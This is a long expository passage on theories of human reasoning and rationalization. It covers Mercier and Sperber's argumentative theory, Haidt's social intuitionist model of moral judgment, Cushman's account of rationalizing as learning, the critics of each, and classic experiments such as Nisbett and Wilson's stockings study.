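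Speakers benefit from giving reasons because people with bad reputations lose partners. The benefit to listeners is less obvious, but the book's claim that reasons express commitments suggests one. Suppose a man refuses to lend his brother money and says that he never lends to relatives, though the real reason may be that he dislikes his brother. If he lends money to his cousin the next week, everyone will know that he broke his own rule, so he may refuse the cousin too. His listeners have then learned something about how he will act, even if he misled them about his motive.

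### Choosing what one can defend

People who expect to justify their decisions may choose whatever is easiest to justify. Psychologists call this reason-based choice. Mercier and Sperber expect it mainly when people have no strong intuition. In such cases the reason comes before the choice and helps produce it, so the person isn't rationalizing, even if the reason is poor.

Itamar Simonson showed the effect in 1989 with packs of beer. Beer A was cheaper than beer B but not as good, and people chose each about equally often when offered only those two. When he also offered some participants beer C, which was no better than B and cost more, more of them chose B. Adding C gave them no information about whether B was worth its higher price than A, but they could now defend choosing B by saying it was as good as C and cheaper. As Simonson predicted, the effect was stronger when participants had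 to justify their choice.

Christopher Hsee (1999) offered people a small heart-shaped chocolate worth fifty cents or a larger cockroach-shaped one worth two dollars. Sixty-eight percent chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easy to defend as reasons, while disgust at a chocolate's shape sounds silly.

Mercier and Sperber suggest ways to test whether reasoning causes a particular mistake. If it does, people should make the mistake more often when they have to justify their decisions and less often when they are distracted, and other animals shouldn't make it at all. One such mistake is the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing a failing project because of what has already been spent on it, as the British and French governments did with the Concorde airliner. Young children seem less prone to it than adults. Pigeons commit it, but only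 when nothing signals that they are in a sunk-cost situation, whereas experimenters always tell human participants that they are in one. These findings are a problem for the view that more reasoning would prevent the mistake.

Mercier warns against concluding that reasoning usually leads to bad decisions. A choice that is easy to justify is often a good one, because other people's standards are often sensible. He and Sperber focus on the exceptions because their theory and the traditional view make different predictions in those cases.

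### Whether bias helps the speaker

Dogramaci doubts that myside bias could have evolved for the reason Mercier and Sperber give. He agrees that we would benefit from making other people believe whatever suits us. But myside bias leads us to argue for what we already believe, and convincing others of that may not benefit us. A woman who knows where to find food may gain by telling others, if they help to gather it, or she may end up with less.

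Dogramaci then considers who has the better evidence. If two people have the same evidence and disagree, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be the irrational one, so on average the speaker gains nothing by winning. If the speaker knows that he has more evidence, he can present it without bias. If he doesn't know whose evidence is better, always pushing his own view will spread the worse-supported view as readily as the better one. Mercier read a draft and suggested that both people should start by assuming that they are right and let listeners work out who is. Dogramaci asks why this would find the truth more efficiently than partly conceding whenever someone disagrees.

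He grants that the two engineers may avoid duplicating work. But he thinks bridges are a special case, because the reasons that bear on everyday choices aren't usually hard to find, and when we miss them, it's usually because of myside bias.

Dogramaci's cases leave out the advantage of getting others' help. A hunter who believes the deer are in the north valley, and who can't hunt them alone, needs to persuade the others to come. He has to act on some belief, and he will naturally act on the one he holds, so he argues for the north valley. But Dogramaci's objection still holds against this account, because the need for help doesn't explain why the hunter fails to look for signs that the deer have moved, when he would want to know that before walking there.

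Commentators on the 2011 paper objected that one-sidedness also makes arguments weaker. If the hunter hasn't thought about the wind, he will have no answer when someone mentions it. The psychologists David Perkins and Deanna Kuhn had found that people defending a view to an experimenter generally didn't anticipate counterarguments, which both psychologists considered a serious failing. Mercier and Sperber reply that the experimenters never argued back, so participants had no reason to make the effort. When Kuhn and colleagues later had people debate a topic, the participants' arguments improved.

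This reply works for conversations, where a speaker gets another chance, but less well for a speech or a letter. Mercier and Sperber think foreseeing objections is a skill that people learn with difficulty, for instance through the formal disputations of medieval universities. But if the skill makes people more persuasive, it is odd that natural selection for persuasion didn't make it easier to learn.

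Another critique, *The enduring enigma of reason*, disputes that reason is a module and that myside bias is an optimal adaptation. It also questions the claim that reason must have evolved because it helped individuals rather than groups. Mercier and Sperber need the bias to benefit the individual who has it, but both engineers benefit from a good bridge, whichever of them argued well. The saving in work is therefore easier to see as an advantage to the pair than to either one.

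### Bias without reasoning

In their *Replies*, Mercier and Sperber write that their hypotheses would be weaker if myside bias were widespread in the mind and not specific to reasoning. Michel and Peters (2020) argue in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason* that it is widespread. They call it "confirmation bias" and define it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

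In one experiment they describe, people watched moving dots and decided whether the overall motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of a marker. When people then estimated the exact direction, their estimates were too far from the marker, on the side they had chosen. One explanation is that after the decision their visual systems gave weight only to dots whose motion was consistent with it.

Other experiments concern confidence. Participants saw two overlaid striped patterns and had to say which had the higher contrast. In a hard version, the contrasts were either 25% and 20% or 50% and 40%. The ratio is the same, and people were equally accurate with both pairs, but they were more confident with the higher-contrast pair. They seem to have relied on the amount of evidence for their answer and neglected the evidence against it, which had grown in proportion.

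Rats behaved similarly. After judging a pattern, they could wait for a sugar pellet, which came only if they were right, or give up and start again. When the pattern and the visual noise over it were both stronger, the rats were no more accurate but waited longer. Monkeys that could swap a risky reward for a small, certain one also acted as though they counted mainly the evidence in favour of their choice. Neither animal was probably preparing to justify its choice.

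Mercier and Sperber argued that such a bias would be disastrous outside reasoning, because a mouse intent on confirming that there are no cats around would soon be dead. Michel and Peters answer that the world usually changes little from one moment to the next, so an animal that sticks to one interpretation will mostly be right and will save the effort of keeping every alternative in mind.

A defender of the theory could say that the rats were trusting a decision, not arguing for it. Mercier and Sperber already make this distinction for people. In their example, a man who remembers leaving his keys in his trousers looks there before his jacket. They don't call that confirmation bias, because he isn't reasoning. Michel and Peters object that if overweighting favourable evidence doesn't count as confirmation bias outside reasoning, it is unclear what could.

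Their evidence makes the bias weaker support for a claim about the purpose of reasoning, since a bias found in rats can't have evolved for winning arguments. But it does not explain the asymmetry, because if people favoured their existing beliefs everywhere, they should be as biased when they judge arguments as when they produce them. The argumentative theory therefore depends heavily on its claim that listeners are fair, for which the evidence is mixed.

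### Reasoning alone

Dogramaci also asks why people would have evolved to reason well together and badly alone. Mercier and Sperber say that modern life has taken reasoning out of the social setting it evolved in. But early humans must sometimes have had to make decisions alone, and someone alone at a flooded river would have gained a lot from considering the case against crossing.

The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. He maintains that it later also came to support abilities that only humans have. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. Feathers, for example, may have first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. If Evans is right, we can infer less about what reasoning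 does now from why it first evolved.

Mercier and Sperber allow that individuals can learn to distance themselves from their own opinions, but say this gives them only imperfect control over their disposition to favor those opinions. They credit the great achievements of reasoning, including science and the abolition of slavery, to exchanges among many people over generations. Even a stubborn bias can help in such exchanges. It may have kept Darwin working obsessively on natural selection, though they suspect that for every Darwin, many others were equally devoted to a wrong idea.

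More recent work puts less weight on origins. In his 2025 entry on reasoning for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mercier writes that discussion seems to help most when people are open-minded but somewhat adversarial. *The Social Epistemology of Reasoning and Argumentation* (2025) treats argument as a form of exchange, drawing on a sociological theory of how people trade benefits. Researchers can study what speakers and listeners gain from such an exchange today without first settling why reasoning evolved.

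## Theory: moral judgment as intuition followed by argument

Before Mercier and Sperber's 2011 paper, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar claim about moral judgment. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that people usually judge an action right or wrong by intuition, and that they reason about it afterwards, mainly to influence others. He called this the social intuitionist model.

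Haidt compares a person reasoning about morality to a lawyer, who knows from the start which side she is on and looks for whatever supports it. The psychologists he criticizes had in effect compared that person to a judge, who hears the evidence before deciding. Someone who reasons like a lawyer may still be defending a correct conclusion.

### The rationalist model

Most researchers in 2001 followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who presented children and adults with moral dilemmas and studied how they resolved them. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted the answers into six levels of sophistication. He thought children moved up the levels as they learned to see a situation from other people's points of view. In his view, people could take sympathy into account, but they made the decision by conscious reasoning.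 Elliot Turiel and his colleagues likewise held that people work out whether an action causes harm or injustice before they judge it morally wrong.

This research relied heavily on the reasons people gave. In 1991 Turiel and colleagues found that people who believed life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who believed it begins later generally did not. They inferred that the belief led to the judgment. Haidt replied that the same correlation would appear if people first felt that abortion was wrong and then adopted a belief that supported the feeling. An interview that records judgments and reasons together can't show which came first.

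### The six links

Haidt counts a moral intuition as a kind of thinking, though it includes a feeling of liking or disliking, so his model does not simply set emotion against thought. The model consists of six links, or processes, and one disagreement can illustrate them all.

Suppose Robert and Maria are old friends who work for the same charity. Robert discovers that Maria has been inflating her travel expenses and tells the director, who dismisses her. Two of their friends, Anna and Ben, discuss what happened. Anna feels at once that Robert has betrayed a friend, and Ben feels, less strongly, that he did the right thing. Both judgments came through the intuitive judgment link. When Ben asks Anna what was so wrong, she uses the post hoc reasoning link, looking for reasons and finding that the sums were small and that Robert could have spoken to Maria first.

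If Anna's reasons change Ben's mind, they do so through the reasoned persuasion link. Haidt thinks this rarely happens in moral arguments, and that when it does, the reasons work by giving the listener a new intuition. Ben may not care that the sums were small. But if Anna asks him to imagine his oldest friend going to his boss behind his back, he may feel hurt on Maria's behalf. The social persuasion link requires no reasons. Ben likes Anna, and just knowing that she condemns Robert draws him toward her view.

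Ben then answers with his own reasons, and the process starts again in Anna. Because Ben's first intuition was weak, Haidt would expect the two friends to end up closer together. If both had felt strongly, as people often do about abortion, each might have provoked the other into thinking of more arguments, and they could have ended up further apart.

The remaining two links describe what Anna might do alone, on her way home. She might reason that she would want a stranger reported for taking a charity's money, that friendship doesn't change who loses it, and that Robert was therefore right. Haidt calls this reasoned judgment and thinks it happens mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, Anna may say that Robert was right while still feeling that he wasn't.

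Or she might picture herself in Robert's place, facing a director who asks whether he knew, and feel how unpleasant it would be to lie. This would be private reflection, in which thinking about a situation triggers a new intuition that conflicts with the old one. She could then follow the stronger intuition or use a principle to choose between the two. Haidt suspects that people usually think about the problem until one side feels right, and then stop. He considers both private links uncommon outside philosophy and formal interviews.

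### What the model leaves to reasoning

Four of the six links in Haidt's model involve reasoning, and he holds that three of those four affect moral judgments. The exception is post hoc reasoning, which does not change the reasoner's own judgment. Readers often take him to have said that moral reasoning does nothing, and two critics charged him with giving it no role. He replied in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* that they had criticized a stripped-down model, which he named the "possum" model. In *Moral Psychology*, an overview of his research, Haidt wrote that reasoning does affect judgment, but mainly between people, "as they talk, gossip, and argue".

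Anna's reasons may therefore be post hoc for her and still help to produce Ben's judgment, as the berry-seeker's remark about birds could produce his listener's belief. Mercier and Sperber's theory requires listeners to tell good arguments from bad ones, whereas in Haidt's model a reason works if it makes the listener feel differently, which a misleading image can also do. William Minozzi and Michael Neblo, two political scientists, object in *Thrasymachus's Blush* (2015) that Haidt therefore has no way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

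The model describes how people judge, without implying that they judge well. Haidt cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad or even disastrous results in public policy. Haidt advises talking to people known for their wisdom and open-mindedness, because they will trigger intuitions that conflict with one's own.

Minozzi and Neblo think his later work drifts from describing moral judgment to advising people to give their political opponents' moral intuitions equal weight. They compare this to teaching the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. Students often accept every step of the proof but still reject the answer, much as people hold on to a moral judgment after running out of reasons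 for it. Teachers don't conclude from this that both answers deserve equal respect.

### Four reasons for doubt

Haidt gives four reasons for doubting that reasoning causes moral judgment. The first is the speed of intuition. People start to evaluate a word or a face within a quarter of a second, and they form nearly the same impression of a stranger from five seconds of behaviour as from much longer observation. Most of this research is about attitudes and first impressions, so it makes quick moral judgment plausible but does not show how often it occurs.

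He then argues that people reason to serve other motives, such as getting along with friends or protecting their view of the world. When people expect to discuss an issue with someone whose opinion they know, they shift their own toward it beforehand. People who learn of an innocent person's suffering sometimes blame the victim, apparently to keep believing that the world is just. Some of this evidence does concern morality, but a biased search for reasons can still produce a judgment, as it may have for the young Baptist in Jones's example.

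Another reason is that people readily make up explanations. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had collected cases, mostly not moral ones, in which people cited causes that could not have affected what they did. Haidt's best moral example comes from research on children. Young children often say that an action is wrong because it gets punished. But Turiel had shown that they also call hitting wrong when nobody punishes it, and other researchers found that they say so even if adults order the hitting. Their judgment therefore can't rest on punishment alone, and Haidt suggests that they are repeating a reason they have heard from adults.

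This example does not show that adults' moral reasons are usually made up too. The psychologist Cordelia Fine points out in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (2006) that the evidence from other fields applies to moral reasons only if people cannot tell what produced their moral judgments. People who had reasoned their way to a judgment could presumably report their reasons correctly.

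Haidt's fourth reason is that moral conduct depends more on emotion than on reasoning. People who score higher on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but he thinks intelligence and self-control may explain both. Psychopaths understand moral rules and the harm they cause, but do not care. Patients with damage to a part of the brain behind the bridge of the nose reason normally, but they no longer respond emotionally to pictures of people dying, and they make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

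This evidence concerns moral action more than moral judgment, and part of it is hard for the model to explain. The brain-damaged patients solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. If emotional reactions produced such judgments, losing the reactions should have changed the judgments. Haidt could answer that the patients are repeating what they learned before the damage, but they would then be judging without the gut feeling his model emphasizes.

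Haidt acknowledges that much of his evidence comes from outside moral judgment, so he offered the model in 2001 as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

### Whether past reasoning trains intuition

Ben approved of Robert instantly. But suppose that years ago, as treasurer of a sports club, he found that a friend was taking money from the till and spent a week deciding what to do. He concluded that people who give money to a club trust whoever looks after it, and that a treasurer who keeps quiet betrays them. That week may be why he now feels that Robert was right. If he tells Anna that donors had trusted the charity, he has thought of this reason after judging Robert, but the same reason may have shaped the intuition behind his judgment.

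In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003), David Pizarro and Paul Bloom accept that moral intuitions are fast and automatic, but argue that earlier thinking helps determine which ones a person has. It can do this by changing how she interprets a situation. In an experiment they cite, people told to watch films of factory accidents in a detached, analytical way showed less physical distress than people told only what the films contained.

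People can also educate their intuitions by choosing what to attend to. Students who took a course on racism taught by an African American professor showed less negative automatic attitudes toward African Americans. These students had chosen the course, so their attitudes may have been changing anyway, but experimenters got a similar result by exposing people to admired African Americans. People can also use this control for worse purposes. Those who knew they would have to decide whether to help someone in a film preferred an objective version of the film to one that would arouse their sympathy. Anna could likewise protect her opinion of Robert by never asking what the charity would have done with the money.

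Fine adds evidence that conscious thought can interrupt a judgment as it forms. In one experiment, participants saw words for positive or negative traits and then judged a person they read about. Most judged the person in line with the words. Those trying to be accurate did not, unless they also had to remember a string of digits. Remembering digits uses attention, which automatic processes do not need, so the participants trying to be accurate must have been correcting their impressions deliberately.

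Fine also argues that deliberate correction can become automatic. Researchers asked people with little prejudice to rate racist jokes. Some had admitted reacting to minorities less well than they thought they should, and they liked the jokes more when distracted. Others had reported no such gap, and distraction did not change their ratings. Fine suggests that this second group had once controlled their prejudice consciously and no longer needed to. But they may just as well have had little prejudice to begin with, since the researchers compared two existing groups and did not follow anyone over time. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which participants resolved beforehand not to stereotype the elderly, women or homeless people. The stereotypes then did not come to mind as they usually would.

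Most of this evidence, like Haidt's, is about impressions of people rather than right and wrong. It also doesn't explain why the participants wanted to be fair, so Haidt could reply that this wish was itself an intuition and that their reasoning still served it. Ben, too, may have spent his week at the sports club defending a feeling he had on the first day. To show that reasoning trained his intuition, we would need to know that he could have ended the week with a different view.

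Pizarro and Bloom concede that Haidt's model allows for all the processes they describe, so the dispute is largely about how much those processes matter. They point out that people have no ready gut reaction to questions such as how much to give to charity, and that some children become vegetarians in families that eat meat. Such reasoning may be rare, but once someone has thought an issue through, she can respond to it automatically for years. Minozzi and Neblo compare reason to a ship's captain, who gives an order every few hours, and intuition to the helmsman, who adjusts the wheel every few minutes. The helmsman acts far more often, but the captain's orders explain why the ship reached its destination.

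Haidt has conceded less than these critics want. He later summarized his position as "intuitive primacy (but not dictatorship)", and he called a 2012 newspaper essay *Reasons Matter (When Intuitions Don't Object)*. In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), he responded to a psychologist who wanted to treat reasoning and intuition as equal partners. He called the partnership "far from equal" and rejected the faith that teaching people to reason well will make them behave better. He allows that the few people who reason their way to unpopular conclusions can change a society by arguing for them. On his account, Ben could have got his view of treasurers from a philosopher's argument that reached him through friends, but he is unlikely to have worked it out alone.

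### Telling the models apart

Haidt proposed interfering with people's reasoning while they make moral judgments. If intuition produces the judgments, the interference should leave them unchanged and only make people worse at justifying them. If reasoning produces them, the judgments should get worse too. Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people excused themselves for taking the easy task only when their minds were free to reason, which goes against the simplest version of Haidt's prediction. Reasoning had evidently changed their judgment, but in their own favour, much as a lawyer argues for a client. So reasoning can be a cause of a moral judgment and still be self-serving.

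He also predicted that reasoning would look more post hoc as conditions became more like ordinary life, with real events, people the participant knows and an audience. The signs would be people disputing the facts of the story or bringing in side issues, keeping their judgment when important facts change, and taking a while to give their first real reason. If Anna condemned Robert just as strongly after learning that he had warned Maria twice, her complaint that he should have spoken to Maria first would probably not have produced her judgment. The delay is weaker evidence, since people may need time to put into words a reason they already have.

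Neither test can detect past reasoning. If Ben trained his intuition years ago, he will judge Robert just as quickly while distracted, as Haidt predicts. Researchers would have to start with an issue that people have not thought about. Some people would reason about it alone and others would discuss it, with half of each group given strong arguments for one side and half given strong arguments for the other. Weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone for quick judgments while distracting them. If the people who reasoned alone had moved toward the side with the better arguments nearly as far as those who discussed the issue, private reasoning would matter more than Haidt allows.

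## Theory: rationalizing as a way to learn from one's own actions

Pizarro and Bloom argued that people can use reasoning to train their intuitions. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people can also use reasoning to learn from their intuitions, and that they rationalize partly for this purpose.

On this theory, rationalizing means working out, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. A man who says he ate the last cookie so that nobody else would feel awkward about taking it may just want to look considerate. It is harder to explain why people come to believe such stories and act on them. In a common experiment, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they value the chosen item more and the other less, and they are more likely to make the same choice again.

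Psychologists usually attribute rationalizing to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with what they think or want. Cushman accepts that the discomfort is real, but says it explains rationalizing only in the way that hunger explains eating. It remains to be explained why people evolved to feel this discomfort, since at first sight they would be better off without it. Suppose a man wants a cookie, knows the cookies are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. He should turn round. If he instead decides that he never wanted a cookie, he is now mistaken about what he wants as well as where he went.

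### Useful fictions

Cushman answers that many actions come from neither reasoning nor error. They can come from instincts, which are innate, from habits, which people learn through reward, or from norms, by which he means ways of acting that people pick up from those around them. None of these requires a belief or a desire. A baby who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct need not believe that heights are dangerous. But heights are dangerous, and babies have the instinct because natural selection favoured those who pulled back.

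If the baby then interprets its action as though it had pulled back for a reason, it may conclude that heights are dangerous. That conclusion is true, even though it isn't why the baby pulled back. Cushman calls this kind of false account a "useful fiction".

The belief can be useful even though the baby was already avoiding the edge, because planning depends on beliefs. An instinct or a habit links one response to one kind of situation. It is quick and takes little effort, but it can misfire when circumstances change, as when a father switches on the light out of habit in a room where his baby is asleep. Planning is slower but copes better with new circumstances.

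Cushman uses the term representational exchange for any process that converts information from one of these systems into a form another can use. A skier who walks down a course and then rehearses it in her hotel room turns beliefs about the slope into habits she can use at eighty miles an hour. Rationalizing works in the opposite direction, from habits to beliefs. It can even recover something a person once knew. For example, someone who remembers disliking a restaurant, but not what he ate there, can work out what was probably wrong with it.

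### Inferring reasons from actions

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, such as points in a game, and the program learns which actions earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and infers what reward they were probably aimed at. Cushman writes the equivalent inference about a person as:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

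Here a is an action, d is desires and b is beliefs. The left side is the probability of certain desires and beliefs, given the action. It is proportional to how likely someone with those desires and beliefs would be to act that way, multiplied by how probable they were to begin with. The last term rules out wild explanations. A woman who recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows, but what she knows about other animals makes it more likely that they bite.

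Suppose Nina comes from a village where nobody eats a certain shellfish during pregnancy, and she has never asked why. When she is pregnant, a friend offers her some. She refuses without thinking, then wonders why. She takes it for granted that she wants a healthy baby, so the only open question is whether the shellfish is harmful. Before the offer, she would have put the chance of that at 20%. She now reasons as though she had known whether it was harmful when she refused. She thinks that, had she known, she would have refused harmful shellfish nine times in ten, and harmless shellfish only three times in ten, because she wasn't hungry.

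P(harmful | refused) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

One refusal has more than doubled her estimate. That increase rests on the false assumption that she knew about the harm, when she really refused because of how she grew up. But if the custom spread because women who followed it had healthier babies, her refusal did depend on the harm without her knowing it.

Months later, Nina's father is recovering from an illness and asks for shellfish soup. Her habit doesn't apply, because the custom concerns only pregnant women. But she now believes that shellfish is harmful, and food that harms an unborn baby may also harm a frail old man, so she makes him chicken soup. If a neighbour asks why she refused shellfish when she was pregnant, and she says that it is harmful, she gives a reason that supports her refusal but did not produce it, even though the same reason did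 produce her decision about the soup.

Cushman uses a real example from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic and especially risky for babies. He thinks most mothers avoid it simply because of the norm. The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that when researchers interviewed the mothers, most said the food could harm their babies. Cushman does not answer this objection. The mothers may have formed this belief by rationalizing the custom, as he would expect, or they may have learned the belief and the custom together.

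### When there is nothing to learn

If Nina refused only because she misheard her friend, she would have refused harmful and harmless shellfish equally often, so her refusal is no evidence of whether the shellfish are harmful. Her estimate should stay at 20%, but if she doesn't realize she misheard, she will still raise it to 43%. Cushman predicts that people will not adopt new beliefs when they can easily dismiss an action as a mistake. For example, someone who jumps away from a rubber snake is unlikely to conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

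Norms can also be out of date. Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg describe a worker who sees older colleagues relying on their pensions, unconsciously follows their example, and finds reasons for saving little himself. His own pension will probably be smaller than theirs, and he would be more likely to notice the difference if he knew he was copying them. Cushman accepts that the world now changes faster than it did when rationalizing evolved, and that a way of acting may be morally wrong even if it helped people survive and reproduce.

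Repeating an action can also strengthen a mistaken rationalization. The philosopher Kyle Stanford and colleagues imagine someone who walks a dog along the road instead of the river and explains this by deciding that the river is frightening. The next day the same impulse leads to the same route, the person explains it the same way, and the fear grows. Nina could make the same mistake. If she treats a second refusal as new evidence, her estimate rises from 43% to 69%, and a third refusal raises it to 87%, although all three came from one custom. She could avoid this by counting the custom only once, but only if she knew it was behind all three refusals.

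### Reputation and predictability

The journal printed 26 commentaries with the article, and several commentators argue that rationalizing mainly serves a social purpose. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think it protects people's reputations, much as a press secretary protects a government's. Cushman had written that his account was compatible with such theories, but Altay and Mercier reply that the two make different predictions. If people rationalize to plan better, an audience should make little difference, and the beliefs they adopt should generally be accurate. If they do it for their reputation, they should do it more in public and should sometimes accept false beliefs.

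Some evidence supports the second view. People are less likely to rationalize actions they took in private. In another study, asking participants to justify a choice made those in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise and those in the United States less likely to do so, in line with what each society values. But this is reason-based choice, so it is weak evidence about how people explain actions they have already taken.

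Altay and Mercier also argue that if rationalizing evolved to improve decisions, it is odd that only humans do it, since other animals have habits and instincts too. But part of the process does occur in other animals. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones cite a finding that capuchin monkeys like a treat less after rejecting it. The monkeys' preferences change to fit their choices, even though they give no reasons and have no need to justify themselves.

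Stanford and colleagues argue that rationalizing is useful mainly because it makes people predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle add that competing fears and desires can make a person's behaviour confusing to others. If the person settles on one account of herself and keeps to it, others can make plans with her, even if the account is inaccurate. Stanford and colleagues found that people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. This shows that moral judgments can distort factual beliefs, but not that the distortion makes anyone more predictable.

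In his reply, Cushman accepts that rationalizing helps people cooperate and communicate, and he adds these benefits to his theory. For example, if a woman tells a friend to eat some cookies, the friend learns only what to do. If she says she eats them for the peanuts, a friend with a peanut allergy knows not to eat them.

He makes a larger concession to the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel, who think he overlooks the most typical kind of rationalizing. In their example, a newspaper seller hands Dana $20 in change when he owes her $1. She tells herself that he sold her a damp newspaper last week, then keeps the money, though she would think it wrong for anyone else to do so. She might have given the money back if she had found no excuse, so the excuse may have helped cause her to keep it.

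Cushman responds by separating self-serving rationalization, like Dana's, from the "self-benefitting" kind that his theory describes. He expects the first generally to make reasoning worse and the second to improve it. The same mechanism may produce both, or there may be two similar mechanisms. If there is only one, people may find it hard to tell whether they have learned from an action or merely excused it.

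### How strong the effect is

The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks researchers have exaggerated the evidence for rationalizing. Cushman relies on an experiment in which people clicked on one of two nonsense words, believing they were unconsciously choosing between holidays in places such as Greece and Thailand. The experimenters had assigned the destination at random. People then gave a higher rating to the place they thought they had chosen, but only by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Stafford calculates that two classic experiments from the 1950s produced shifts of about 11% and 13%, which are larger but still far from a change of mind.

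Cushman replies that his theory predicts small effects here. Psychologists study choices that are random or mistaken because any change in belief then clearly results from rationalizing. But a random choice contains no information, so a sensible person should learn little from it. He expects a larger effect in someone who feels strongly drawn to Greece at a travel agent's and tries to work out why. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves him without a measurement of that larger effect.

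Cushman finds some support in research described by the psychologist Wim De Neys. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. Some people get this right at once but can explain it only after further thought. Their explanation is sound even though it comes after the answer, and it may help them with the next puzzle of the same kind. Saxe and Nettle suggest testing for such benefits directly. If Cushman is right, training people to rationalize should improve their later plans, and preventing them from rationalizing should make their plans worse.

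### Whether the new beliefs are real

Walter Veit and colleagues, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ask whether the beliefs and desires that people gain by rationalizing are real or fictional. If people have nothing like beliefs before they rationalize, Cushman's view is close to that of philosophers who deny that beliefs exist. If they already have rudimentary beliefs, it is unclear what makes the new ones fictional.

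Veit and colleagues recommend the second option. On their view, Nina's avoidance of shellfish already amounts to a rudimentary belief that it is harmful, and by explaining her refusal she puts this belief into words and commits herself to it. Her story about what went on in her head is false, but it fits a real pattern in her behaviour. The philosopher Adina Roskies points out that later stories may be true, because once Nina has the belief and acts on it, she is right to give it as her reason.

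Cushman answers mainly by defending the claim that people act on beliefs and desires. A thermostat only behaves as though it wanted a warm room, but experiments show that people predict the results of their actions and choose accordingly. This doesn't settle whether Nina's belief was new. It would help to know whether she would have served her father the shellfish soup if she had never thought about her refusal. If so, she gained the belief by rationalizing; otherwise, she already had something like it.

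The four theories are partly compatible, because the same explanation can impress a listener and help the speaker plan. They differ on the main benefit of rationalizing, and so predict different experimental results.

| Theory | What rationalizing is for | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzban's press secretary | Making the best impression that other people will believe | People give false reasons even when accuracy pays, mostly where the truth would embarrass them. |
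| Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory | Persuading others and justifying oneself | People are biased when they produce arguments but fair when they judge other people's. |
| Haidt's social intuitionist model | Influencing other people's moral judgments | Interfering with people's reasoning makes their justifications worse but leaves most of their moral judgments unchanged. |
| Cushman's representational exchange | Turning the information in habits, instincts and norms into beliefs and desires | People who rationalize a useful action plan better in new situations, even if they never explain themselves to anyone. |

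## Experiments on people in which the real cause is known

All four theories hold that people often give reasons that did not produce their conclusions. This is hard to check in everyday life. A woman may say she bought a coat because it was warm, when she really bought it because the sales assistant flattered her, and neither of them can tell. So psychologists supply a cause themselves, or arrange things so that the reason a person gives can't be the true one, and then ask the person to explain what they did.

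### Stockings, a teacher and a detergent

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

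When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When he asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misheard him or he was mad. Nisbett and Wilson had found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with smells. They did not know why it occurred, but guessed that shoppers may habitually look at everything before deciding, which would favour whatever they see last.

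The experiment doesn't show which shoppers the position influenced. If position had no effect, about a quarter of them would still have picked the pair on the right. Any one shopper's denial may therefore be true, but the denials can't all be true.

In another study, students watched one of two versions of a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

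In this case, the conclusion came first. The students' dislike of the man made his accent grate, and they then cited the accent as a reason for disliking him. If the accent had produced the dislike, the students who saw the warm version should have disliked him too.

People can also leave out a cause without naming a false one. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them questions such as to name a detergent. The pair was meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When asked immediately afterwards to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recite nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers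 used it or that they liked the box.

Those reasons may well be partly right. A student whose mother uses Tide is presumably more likely to think of it, and "ocean" and "moon" may only have added enough to make the student name it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that many of the causes they studied may have been necessary but not sufficient, so people could be right to think something else mattered more. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But the students seem to have been guessing, because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number who did was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

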